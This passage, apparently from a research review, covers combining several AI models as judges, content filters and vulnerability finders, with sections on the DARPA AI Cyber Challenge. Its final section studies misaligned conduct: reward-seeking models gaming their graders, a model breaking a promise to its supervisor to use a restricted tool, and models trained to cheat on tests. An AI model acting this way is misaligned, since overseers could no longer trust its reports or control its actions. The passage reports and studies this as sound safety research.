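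Test results can hide this problem. Half of the traffic in Atif and Ali's tests was malicious, and 76% of the trees' alerts on the unfamiliar network were genuine. If only 0.01% of the traffic were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alert in 3,000 would be genuine.

Basciano and colleagues' best combined detector caught 93% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1.45%, but only 59% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the example above, about one alert in 18 would be genuine at the lower rate. A second checker that raises false alarms on different cases could clear many of the false alerts, depending on how the defender combines the two verdicts.

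## How should the verdicts of several different models be combined?

The best rule depends on whether the models' findings can be easily checked. If they can, a defender gains by pooling them all. If the models' combined verdict is final, the choice of rule mainly trades misses against false alarms, and no rule corrects mistakes that all the models share.

### One panel, four rules

Suppose three models each miss 10% of harmful cases and raise a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. An "any flags" rule blocks a case if at least one model flags it, majority voting requires two flags, and unanimity requires three. The defender can also accept unanimous verdicts and send disagreements to a more expensive check, such as a human expert, who in this example is always right.

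Now suppose that on 40% of cases a single random draw makes the three models all right or all wrong, and that they err independently on the rest. Their error correlation is then 0.4, almost the same as the 0.39 that Kohli measured among AI judges.

| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, correlation 0.4 | False alarms, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
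| Any flags | 0.1% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| All must flag | 27.1% | 0.01% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Expert checks disagreements | 0.1% | 0.01% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

Correlation raises the misses under "any flags" about fortyfold, though the rule still misses less than half as many harmful cases as one model. It also lowers the rule's false alarms, because the models' false alarms overlap more. Sending disagreements to the expert leaves the same number of misses as "any flags", since a harmful case that all three models pass causes no disagreement. The expert removes most of the false alarms but has to examine 8.6% of all safe cases.

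Which rule is better also depends on how rare harmful cases are. With correlated errors, switching from majority voting to "any flags" catches another 1.6% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks another 8.1% of safe ones. For each extra harmful case caught, the switch adds about 45 false alarms if one case in ten is harmful, and about 50,000 if one in 10,000 is.

### Between one flag and a majority

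*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the "any flags" rule on database queries written by AI. Six open-weight models wrote 492 queries. Panels of one to six of the same models then judged them, and a panel accepted a query only if every member approved it. Some single judges approved nearly all of the correct queries but also more than 60% of the faulty ones. Panels of four or five accepted few faulty queries but rejected more of the correct ones. Panels with weaker models tended to do worse than others of the same size. Five of the six models had answered almost every request correctly, so the acceptance rates for faulty queries are estimated from few examples.

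A defender can also require more than one flag but less than a majority. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge AI-written feedback on students' faulty programs. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected raised that to 30.9%, and the panel still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback.

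Majority voting does badly here because it amplifies whatever most judges tend to do. If three independent judges each catch 25% of harmful cases, at least two will catch a given harmful case only 16% of the time, but at least one will catch it 58% of the time. A defender whose models are too lenient therefore needs a low threshold for flagging a case. Choosing that threshold takes labelled examples. Jain and colleagues used human labels to set theirs at four votes, and 69% of the invalid feedback still got through.

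### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much correlation reduces the value of a panel. If *k* models have a mean error correlation of *r*, their effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

This is the number of unrelated models whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. The three models in the example are worth 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7 votes. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel can be worth more than 2.5 votes.

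Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth only 2.18 independent votes on the main test. Five judges were already worth 1.96 on average. The table compares the panel with its best member on four tests of 1,000 questions each. In the first two tests, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they choose which of two explanations better fits a story, and in the fourth, which of two chatbot replies is better.

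| Test | Majority vote | Best judge | Weighted by accuracy | Dawid–Skene | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones but voted independently. On MNLI, the real panel fell 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

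People also disagree about many of these questions. The first three tests have labels from 100 people per question, and the official answer is whichever label most of them chose. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI questions had a label that at least 80% of the people chose. Debatable official answers inflate the correlation, much as errors in an answer key do, but they can't fully explain it. On the 179 clearer questions, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, which has definite answers, it was worth 1.99.

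The simulation also allowed for difficulty by using separate error rates for questions on which people disagreed a little, a moderate amount or a lot. This accounted for only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. Measuring difficulty by human disagreement avoids inferring it from the models' own mistakes, which Jo and colleagues identified as a problem. However, a question that is easy for people may still be hard for every language model.

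Newer models and larger panels have not raised the number much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language tests. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. A different panel of 32 was worth only 1.7 votes when judging whether online comments were toxic, a task much closer to content screening.

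Changing which models were on a panel helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them, usually with much weaker models that made different mistakes. The best replacements raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The researchers selected and tested these panels on the same questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

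### Why the effective number can mislead

A panel with a higher effective number of votes isn't always more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56 on 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench. This made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven, including five much weaker open-weight models, was equivalent to 3.8 votes and was right 91.5% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the panel of three 68.0%, a difference of only ten pairs.

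The number is an even poorer guide to how often every model will miss the same case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, predicted the accuracy of panels by assuming that difficulty varies smoothly from case to case, rather than that the models sometimes act as one. If each model misses a share *m* of harmful cases, this assumption makes the chance that all *k* models miss a case equal to the product of

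(m · s + j) / (s + j), for j = 0, 1, ..., k − 1

where *s* is 1/*r* − 1. For the three models in the example, *s* is 1.5 and the product is 0.10 × 0.46 × 0.61, or 2.8%. The shared-draw version gave 4.1% with the same correlation between each pair. With ten models, the smooth version gives 0.6% and the shared-draw version 4.0%, although both panels are worth 2.2 votes. A defender who uses "any flags" therefore has to count the cases that every model misses, because the correlation between pairs does not determine that number.

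Yang and colleagues applied their prediction mainly to panels made by asking one model several times. The errors in the repeated answers had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on a test of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 8 to 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation were wrong by less than one. Panels of models from different families also did worse than independence would predict.

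### Giving some models more weight

If one model is known to be better than the others, its vote can count for more. In Kohli's tests, weighting judges by their accuracy barely changed the results because the weights were so similar. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%, so no four of them could outweigh the other five, and the weights could only break ties. On SNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, so the defender would have done better to use that judge alone.

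Accuracy weights require labelled cases, which a defender may not have. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. They developed the method for medical records, but it works for any panel that judges the same cases:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority verdict.
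2. Treat those answers as correct and work out how often each model misses harmful cases and flags safe ones.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability that each case is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose that one case in ten is harmful and the method has estimated the error rates used in the example, 10% misses and 5% false alarms. Two models flag a case and the third passes it. The chance of a harmful case with these verdicts is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.0081, and the chance of a safe one is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0021. The probability that the case is harmful is therefore 79%.

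Multiplying the error rates in this way assumes that the models err independently. If two of the three share a base model and make the same mistakes, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are reliable. It then gives less weight to the third, which may be the only one able to correct them.

This may be why the method did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. No stable method that Kohli tried closed more than 11% of the gap on any test. Another method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

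A small labelled sample may be more useful for choosing a rule than for fine-tuning the weights. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes a program that used 100 labelled examples to choose among majority voting and three alternatives. On eight datasets of factual claims, it chose majority voting every time.

### When a panel beats a larger model

An earlier experiment seems to contradict Kohli's results. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Command R, from the researchers' own company, Cohere. The judges marked answers to factual questions, and the researchers measured how well their marks agreed with people's, after allowing for chance agreement. The panel did better than GPT-4 on all three sets of questions and cost less than a seventh as much to run.

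| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, so Kohli is mistaken in suggesting that the two studies differ because the panel was compared with the average judge. GPT-4 was not on the panel and was unusually bad at this task, in which the judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. GPT-4 seemed to overthink this, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to.

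The panel did slightly better than its own best member on two sets and slightly worse on the third. This is much closer to Kohli's finding that a panel does about as well as its best judge or somewhat worse. The results are compatible because a panel can beat a large model outside the panel without doing much better than its own members.

In both studies, the best judge also changed from one set of questions to another. A buyer without labelled cases cannot know which model to choose, and in 2024 the obvious choice, GPT-4, would have been wrong. A panel protects against choosing the wrong model, even if it never beats the best judge. It also dilutes a model's bias towards its own work. On one set of questions, Verga and colleagues found that each model that also acted as a judge inflated its own score more than any other judge did.

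### Which verdicts need a second look

Many systems send a case to a person or a more expensive model when the cheap models disagree. As the three-model example showed, this cannot catch a mistake that they all make. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested an alternative, which is to check the cases that the panel accepts. Three small models judged claims from memory. Half of the claims were true, and half had been made false by changing a number. In the more expensive check, the same models judged a claim again with trusted evidence. Accepting a false claim corresponds to a miss.

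| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judgements made with evidence, per 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Accept only if unanimous | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Check disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Check whatever the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking the claims on which the models disagreed recovered many true claims but left in place every false claim that all the models had accepted. Checking the claims that a majority had accepted took about the same number of judgements and removed every false claim.

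Zhou and Lin propose testing a panel on labelled false claims before deciding whether it needs this extra check. They recommend the check if the judges' misses have a correlation above 0.15, unanimous misses occur more than 1.5 times as often as independence would predict, and a statistical test shows that this excess is unlikely to be due to chance. On claims that contradicted themselves, the panel never met these conditions, and majority voting accepted only 1.3% of the false claims. Giving the judges evidence anyway raised this to 13.8%, because they compared each claim with the evidence and overlooked the contradiction within the claim.

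The perfect scores in the table are a best case, since the evidence directly contradicted the altered numbers. When a basic search program had to find evidence for scientific claims, checking the majority's acceptances still reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%. The panel also needs retesting when the kinds of error change. The panel that had passed testing on self-contradictory claims accepted up to 43% of false claims when the errors were altered numbers instead.

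The method suits decisions where acceptance is fairly rare or a mistake would be serious, such as approving a change to important software. It would require far too much checking for a chatbot filter, which passes almost everything. In the three-model example, the majority vote passes about 98% of safe cases, so checking every case it passed would mean checking nearly all the traffic.

### When a cheap check can settle the matter

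Checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than finding it, as when a program can be run against tests. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) gave ten small models programming problems and faulty programs to repair. The group solved up to 83% more problems than its best member when a problem counted as solved if any model's program passed the tests. The group also had more attempts, so letting the best model try again might have produced some of the same gain.

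Picking the programs that most resembled the others worked badly because several models often produced the same wrong solution, a problem Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the "popularity trap". When they could test only a few programs per problem, picking ones that differed from each other worked better and achieved up to 95% of the possible gain.

Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) took twelve answers from one model to each of 30 competition mathematics problems, then used a panel of four models from different families, including that one, to choose among them. The model's own most common answer was right on 11 problems. The panel's preferred answer was right on 17, the most that any method of choosing could have achieved. The models' right answers coincided, while their wrong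 answers were scattered across many numbers.

The method works less well when models also agree on wrong answers. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on those mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and 14% of a broader test with up to ten options per question. Content filters have only two possible verdicts, so filters that misjudge the same input always give the same wrong verdict.

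Searching for software flaws is different because a defender can often confirm a reported flaw by making the program fail. Suppose that three models each find 30% of the flaws in a program, with an error correlation of 0.4 as before. Pooling and checking all their reports would reveal 51% of the flaws. Keeping only the flaws that at least two models report would leave 25%, fewer than one model finds alone. Even a weak model can help if it finds flaws the others miss, since checking removes its false reports.

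Correlation still matters, because three independent models would find 66%. Each false report also takes time to check. The check may be less reliable than it looks, because a repair can pass every available test and still be wrong. Pooling more repairs then makes it more likely that a faulty one will pass.

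## What has using several models achieved in cyber defence?

Systems that combine several methods have found more software flaws than any one of those methods alone. Combining tools has helped less with repairs, because the best single tool already fixes most of the flaws that any of them can fix. Much of the evidence comes from one contest in which every team used models from more than one company, so its results cannot show what a second supplier adds.

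### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the teams' code, the organisers' records and discussions with both groups. They include organisers and members of three finalist teams, one of which won.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in the summer of 2025. Each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. For about 143 hours, their systems worked through 53 tasks based on real C and Java programs, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others only recent changes to one.

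A system could earn up to 2 points for finding a flaw, which it had to prove by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It could earn up to 6 for a repair that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. Systems could also earn points for judging whether another tool's warnings were genuine, and for correctly grouping their findings about the same flaw. Late submissions earned less, and frequent mistakes reduced a team's score.

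Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, give the results and spending of all seven teams.

| Team | Approach | Flaws found | Correct patches | Computing | Models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods | 43 | 31 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed steps, with cheaper models for some of them | 28 | 19 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 219.4 |
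| Theori | Language-model agents in charge throughout | 34 | 20 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Simple design with 23 model strategies | 28 | 14 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering many techniques | 28 | 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Conventional testing, with models in minor roles | 41 | 3 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 105.0 |
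| Lacrosse | Conventional testing, with several models for analysis and repair | 1 | 1 | $7,100 | $700 | 9.6 |

Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the teams together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of those. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws and exclude five unscored tasks, which may explain the difference. They also raise the count of previously unknown flaws from 18 to 25.

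### How Atlantis worked

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. They designed their system, Atlantis, to include any technique that found something the others missed. It handled each task in five steps:

1. A manager program set a budget for the task and started two bug-finding systems. One worked with both languages, and the other specialised in either C or Java.
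2. Each system ran several methods side by side. Most were forms of fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Other methods calculated which input would reach a particular part of the code, or asked a language model to write a script that generated suitable inputs. The methods shared promising inputs with one another.
3. The manager reran each crashing input to confirm the crash, and discarded duplicates.
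4. It passed each new crash to the patching agents, which are language models with tools for reading, editing and testing code. The team used eight kinds of agent, six of its own and two open-source ones, spread over several machines. The agents on each machine took turns until one produced a patch that compiled, passed the tests and stopped the crash.
5. The manager tested the patch again with the organisers' own scripts, then submitted it with the crashing input.

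The patching agents used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*, the team put agents that used the same company's models on the same machine, so that they would take turns and stay within that company's usage limits. The paper also explains that the agents did not vote because two correct patches can look quite different, so counting matching answers would not work. A computer can instead test whether each patch stops the crash.

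### Did variety win the contest?

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how reliably the systems ran. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, probably because the files for testing Wireshark took up about a terabyte and filled their disks. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and its system never recovered. Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the final and finished with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up.

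Variety may have contributed to that reliability. Team Atlanta considers fault tolerance a main advantage of using several agents, because the others can carry on if one fails. Despite this variety, Atlantis failed without warning on all the tasks based on Apache POI, a Java library in which the organisers had planted seven flaws.

Using several suppliers cannot explain the win by itself, because all seven teams used models from at least two companies for patching. Five teams, including Lacrosse, which came last, used models from three. Teams also did not need expensive models to do well. Trail of Bits avoided the most powerful reasoning models and came second, relying mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

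The strongest evidence against crediting a mix of models comes from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied on conventional fuzzing and used language models mainly to help write starting inputs. It spent $1,100 on models to Team Atlanta's $29,400 and found only two fewer flaws. It came sixth largely because, by its own account, a bug in its submission software cost it most of its points for patches.

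Zhang and colleagues also tested simple methods under laboratory conditions. Conventional fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, and one basic patching agent repaired 31. They conclude that a system applying such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

The Atlantis team's logs show which part of the system produced each of its 118 confirmed crashing inputs.

| Part of Atlantis | Use of language models | Share of crashing inputs |
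|---|---|---|
| Standard fuzzer supplied with each task | None | 49.2% |
| Starting inputs supplied with each task | None | 7.6% |
| Specialist system for C | Some | 15.3% |
| Specialist system for Java | Some | 12.7% |
| Generator that works from a description of the input format | Moderate | 6.8% |
| Agents that look for suspicious code and write inputs to test it | Heavy | 5.9% |
| Calculation of inputs that reach a chosen part of the code | Only during development | 1.7% |
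| Word lists for altering inputs | Light | 0% |
| Unknown | | 0.8% |

The supplied fuzzer and starting inputs account for 56.8% of the total. These shares do not show what Atlantis would have missed without each part, because several inputs can trigger the same flaw, and the credit goes to whichever part produced the final input, even if it built on another part's work. Kim, Han and colleagues say that the other methods often opened up areas of code where the standard fuzzer then found a flaw.

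Using a variety of methods helped find flaws that fuzzing alone could not. The seven teams together found 22 of the 29 flaws that Zhang and colleagues' fuzzing test missed, and six of the teams found between 7 and 16 each. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that covered only recent changes, where a language model could read the new code and work out what input would break it. Others required an input in a strict format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which random alterations rarely produce. Fuzzing found 75% of the flaws in C but only 17% of those in Java, where inputs tend to have more structure.

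This supports pairing a language model with a different kind of tool, but not necessarily with another language model. Grasso and colleagues' tests with different views of a program suggest the same.

Combining all seven teams' results would have raised the number of flaws found from Team Atlanta's 43 to 54, a gain of about a quarter. If the teams' misses had been unrelated, fewer than one of the 63 flaws would have escaped all seven, but nine did. Some were behind steps such as encryption, where language models made mistakes in long calculations. Others were in the Java library PDFBox, where one easily triggered flaw kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach deeper ones.

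Nobody has rerun the contest's systems with parts removed, which would directly measure what each part adds. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, built a platform that could make such tests possible. It runs several systems on the same program, gives each a fixed budget, and lets them share inputs, crashes and patches. They adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finders to it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, within 24 hours and $50 of model use per project.

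Those results show that the bug-finders work outside the contest, but not that they work better together. Chin and colleagues have shown that systems can exchange results on the platform, but have not measured whether this works better than running one system alone. When they wrote their paper, Atlantis was the only finalist they had adapted. They cite earlier research in which a mixture of fuzzers outperformed any single fuzzer with the same resources, but those fuzzers were conventional programs.

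### Three models and 121 possible flaws

In November 2026, the software supply-chain company Echo found much larger differences between language models (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Echo gave three models the same code from three widely used open-source projects. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. They produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and flaws that no input could reach, leaving 121 distinct potential issues.

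Only one issue appeared in all three models' findings, while 100 appeared in just one model's. Chance could produce this pattern even if the models had the same abilities. If the code contained 300 issues and each model independently noticed a random 16% of them, the expected results would be very close to Echo's.

| Number of models that found the issue | Echo's test | Three random searches |
|---|---|---|
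| One | 100 | 102 |
| Two | 20 | 19 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

The match shows that models with identical abilities could overlap this little if each noticed only a small part of what was there. It does not prove that the models search at random, because the figures of 300 and 16% come from fitting Echo's counts. If each model does notice only a small part, three runs of one model might differ just as much. Mitchell mentions no repeated runs, and without them the test cannot separate differences between models from differences between attempts.

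Other tests show both differences between models and variation between runs of the same model. The security company Vidoc asked two models to reproduce a known flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 failed every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. More attempts are unlikely to remove that difference. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, however, the same Qwen model matched the best models in six of eight attempts, did less well in one, and returned nothing in another.

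Echo's count of 121 issues may also overstate how much the models disagreed. Two models are less likely to report the same false flaw than the same real one, so any false alarms that passed Echo's checks would reduce the overlap between the models' findings. Echo sent 55 findings rated high or critical for automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. In some cases, models found the same issue but judged it differently. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it low.

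Cost is still a reason to try a second model. Searching the three projects cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so adding the two cheaper models raised the bill by only 17%. Mythos produced the most findings that held up when checked, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project and GLM-5.3 found issues that the other two missed. A defender could instead run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times for the price of one Mythos search, but nobody has published a comparison of those two options on this code.

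Echo sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that one model is not enough. *Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, reaches a similar conclusion from a test of four models on two codebases. Together, the models found much more than any one of them did, and even a much smaller model was useful as a second opinion. SRLabs compared the types of flaw each model found, which is a rougher measure than counting individual flaws.

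Some defenders already use several models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks has searched its products for vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Mythos and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. About 30% of the findings were false alarms, but the rate fell as the company adapted the models to its own software.

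### Combining models to repair flaws

Kim, Han and colleagues ran three tests of the Atlantis patching agents, which show how much the other agents added to the best one's results. In this table, a fix is a patch that passed automated checks.

| Test | Best agent | Fixed by the best agent | Fixed only by others, after the best agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice round, 34 flaws | Vincent | 34 | 0 |
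| Team's own test, 22 flaws | MultiRetrieval | 20 | 2 |
| Final, 42 flaws | MultiRetrieval | 29 | About 5 |

In the practice round, all seven agents tried to fix every flaw, and at least two succeeded on each one. The scores were high partly because the team had improved its agents after seeing those flaws.

The team's own test used new flaws. MultiRetrieval failed to fix two of them, but much weaker agents fixed both. One of these agents was Aider, a simple open-source tool that makes a single attempt without refining it. Kim, Han and colleagues suggest that complicated designs sometimes hinder a model. A weak agent can therefore be worth keeping as a last resort, since it costs little and automated tests reject most of its failed fixes.

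Kim, Han and colleagues overstate the gain from combining agents in the final. They compare the 42 flaws that Atlantis patched with the 29 that MultiRetrieval patched, and conclude that combining agents was crucial. But some of the other 13 flaws are missing from the logs, and MultiRetrieval has no recorded attempt at several of them. After examining the 42 patches by hand, the organisers accepted only 31 as correct.

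A single agent can fix many flaws. *Prism* (2026) reports that another of the Atlantis agents, working alone, fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest. Zhang and colleagues also compared MultiRetrieval with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running both on the same Claude model. MultiRetrieval correctly repaired 31 of the 63 flaws and Claude Code 33, but together they repaired only 36.

The widest comparison across companies is Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). It tested ten combinations of coding agent and model on the same 63 flaws, using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each combination had up to three attempts per flaw and received the error messages from failed attempts. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent.

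The researchers read all 630 patches and found 145 that passed every automated check but were wrong. All 145 were for 34 of the 63 flaws. If wrong patches had occurred at random, about 58 flaws would have had at least one. For a flaw based on Wireshark, many agents trusted a length that an attacker could set. For another, many agents restricted a dangerous feature of the Java logging library Log4j to certain protocols, when the correct repair was to disable it.

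A system can avoid some of these errors by choosing among several patches. Team Atlanta gave another agent, running GPT-5.3 Codex, only the patches that had passed the automated checks and asked it to pick the best. Its choices were correct at least as often as patches from the best single combination. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more did not reliably help. The researchers think comparing patches helps because a patch that merely hides a crash is easier to recognise beside one that removes the cause.

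This test does not show that the candidate patches have to come from different models. Each combination ran only once on each flaw, so the test did not compare this mix of patches with several from the best combination. The agent that chose among the patches could also share blind spots with the agents that wrote them, especially those running the same model.

### Why finding gains more than fixing

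Combining tools helps most when each one finds only a small share of the issues. In the example fitted to Echo's results, one model finds 16% of the issues and three together find 41%, about 2.5 times as many. The best patching combinations already repair about 71% of flaws, so adding more tools could increase the number repaired by a factor of about 1.4 at most.

Models also have more information to start from when they repair flaws than when they look for them. A model looking for flaws has to decide where to search in perhaps millions of lines of code, so models with different habits search different places. A model repairing a flaw usually starts with an input that crashes the program and a report of where the program failed. If the report points to the cause, most competent agents make the same small change, such as adding a missing check on the size of an input. Many agents fail on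 the same flaws when the report doesn't point to the cause. For example, no team in the contest repaired any of four flaws that made Java programs loop forever, because a program that never finishes gives little indication of where the fault is.

A defender can also pool every confirmed flaw, but can apply only one patch for each, and a patch that passes the tests may still be wrong. Between 38% and 46% of the patches that passed Zhang and colleagues' automated checks were wrong. A second patch is useful only if a person or another system can tell which is better.

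Finding more potential flaws still requires more people to check them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that reviewers had examined about 1,900 of the potential flaws Mythos found and confirmed 90.8% of those. Another 21,000 were still waiting for review, and Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of reviewers.

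## Would diversity protect against shared misalignment, collusion or a deliberate attacker?

Diversity probably makes collusion harder and slows an attacker down, but it may do little about bad aims that similar training produces in every developer's models. Benchmark error correlations are weak evidence about any of these threats, because each model answers the same fixed questions alone. In deployment, a model may behave well only when it expects someone to grade it, defenders may read one another's work, and an attacker may choose which cases the defenders face.

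### Could separately trained models end up with the same aim?

Much of a leading model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, the model's behaviour doesn't show which of the two it has learned.

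*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models follow their grader's preferences or their developer's by changing what the models believed each wanted. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned two versions of each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; the other version's documents reversed these preferences. The contrast was necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

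In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was more honest than the other when it believed that honesty would benefit it, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A buyer who tested both copies only when they believed honesty would benefit them would have chosen the late one.

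The researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership respectively, and the method correctly identified each model's aim on short programming tasks. They also applied it to models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, that training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, according to a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

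### Why similar training might favour it

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows such habits with the Price equation, which biologists use for changes in gene frequency under natural selection. In a simple case, where training keeps attempts in proportion to their scores, the share *s* of attempts that show the habit changes in each round by

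s · (1 − s) · (w₁ − w₀) / w

Here w₁ is the average score of attempts with the habit, w₀ the average without it, and *w* the overall average. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.5. The share of attempts with the habit rises from 10% to 11.8% in the first round. If these two averages stay the same, it reaches about 81% after 20 rounds. Real training is more complicated, and a model may learn to score just as well without thinking about the grader.

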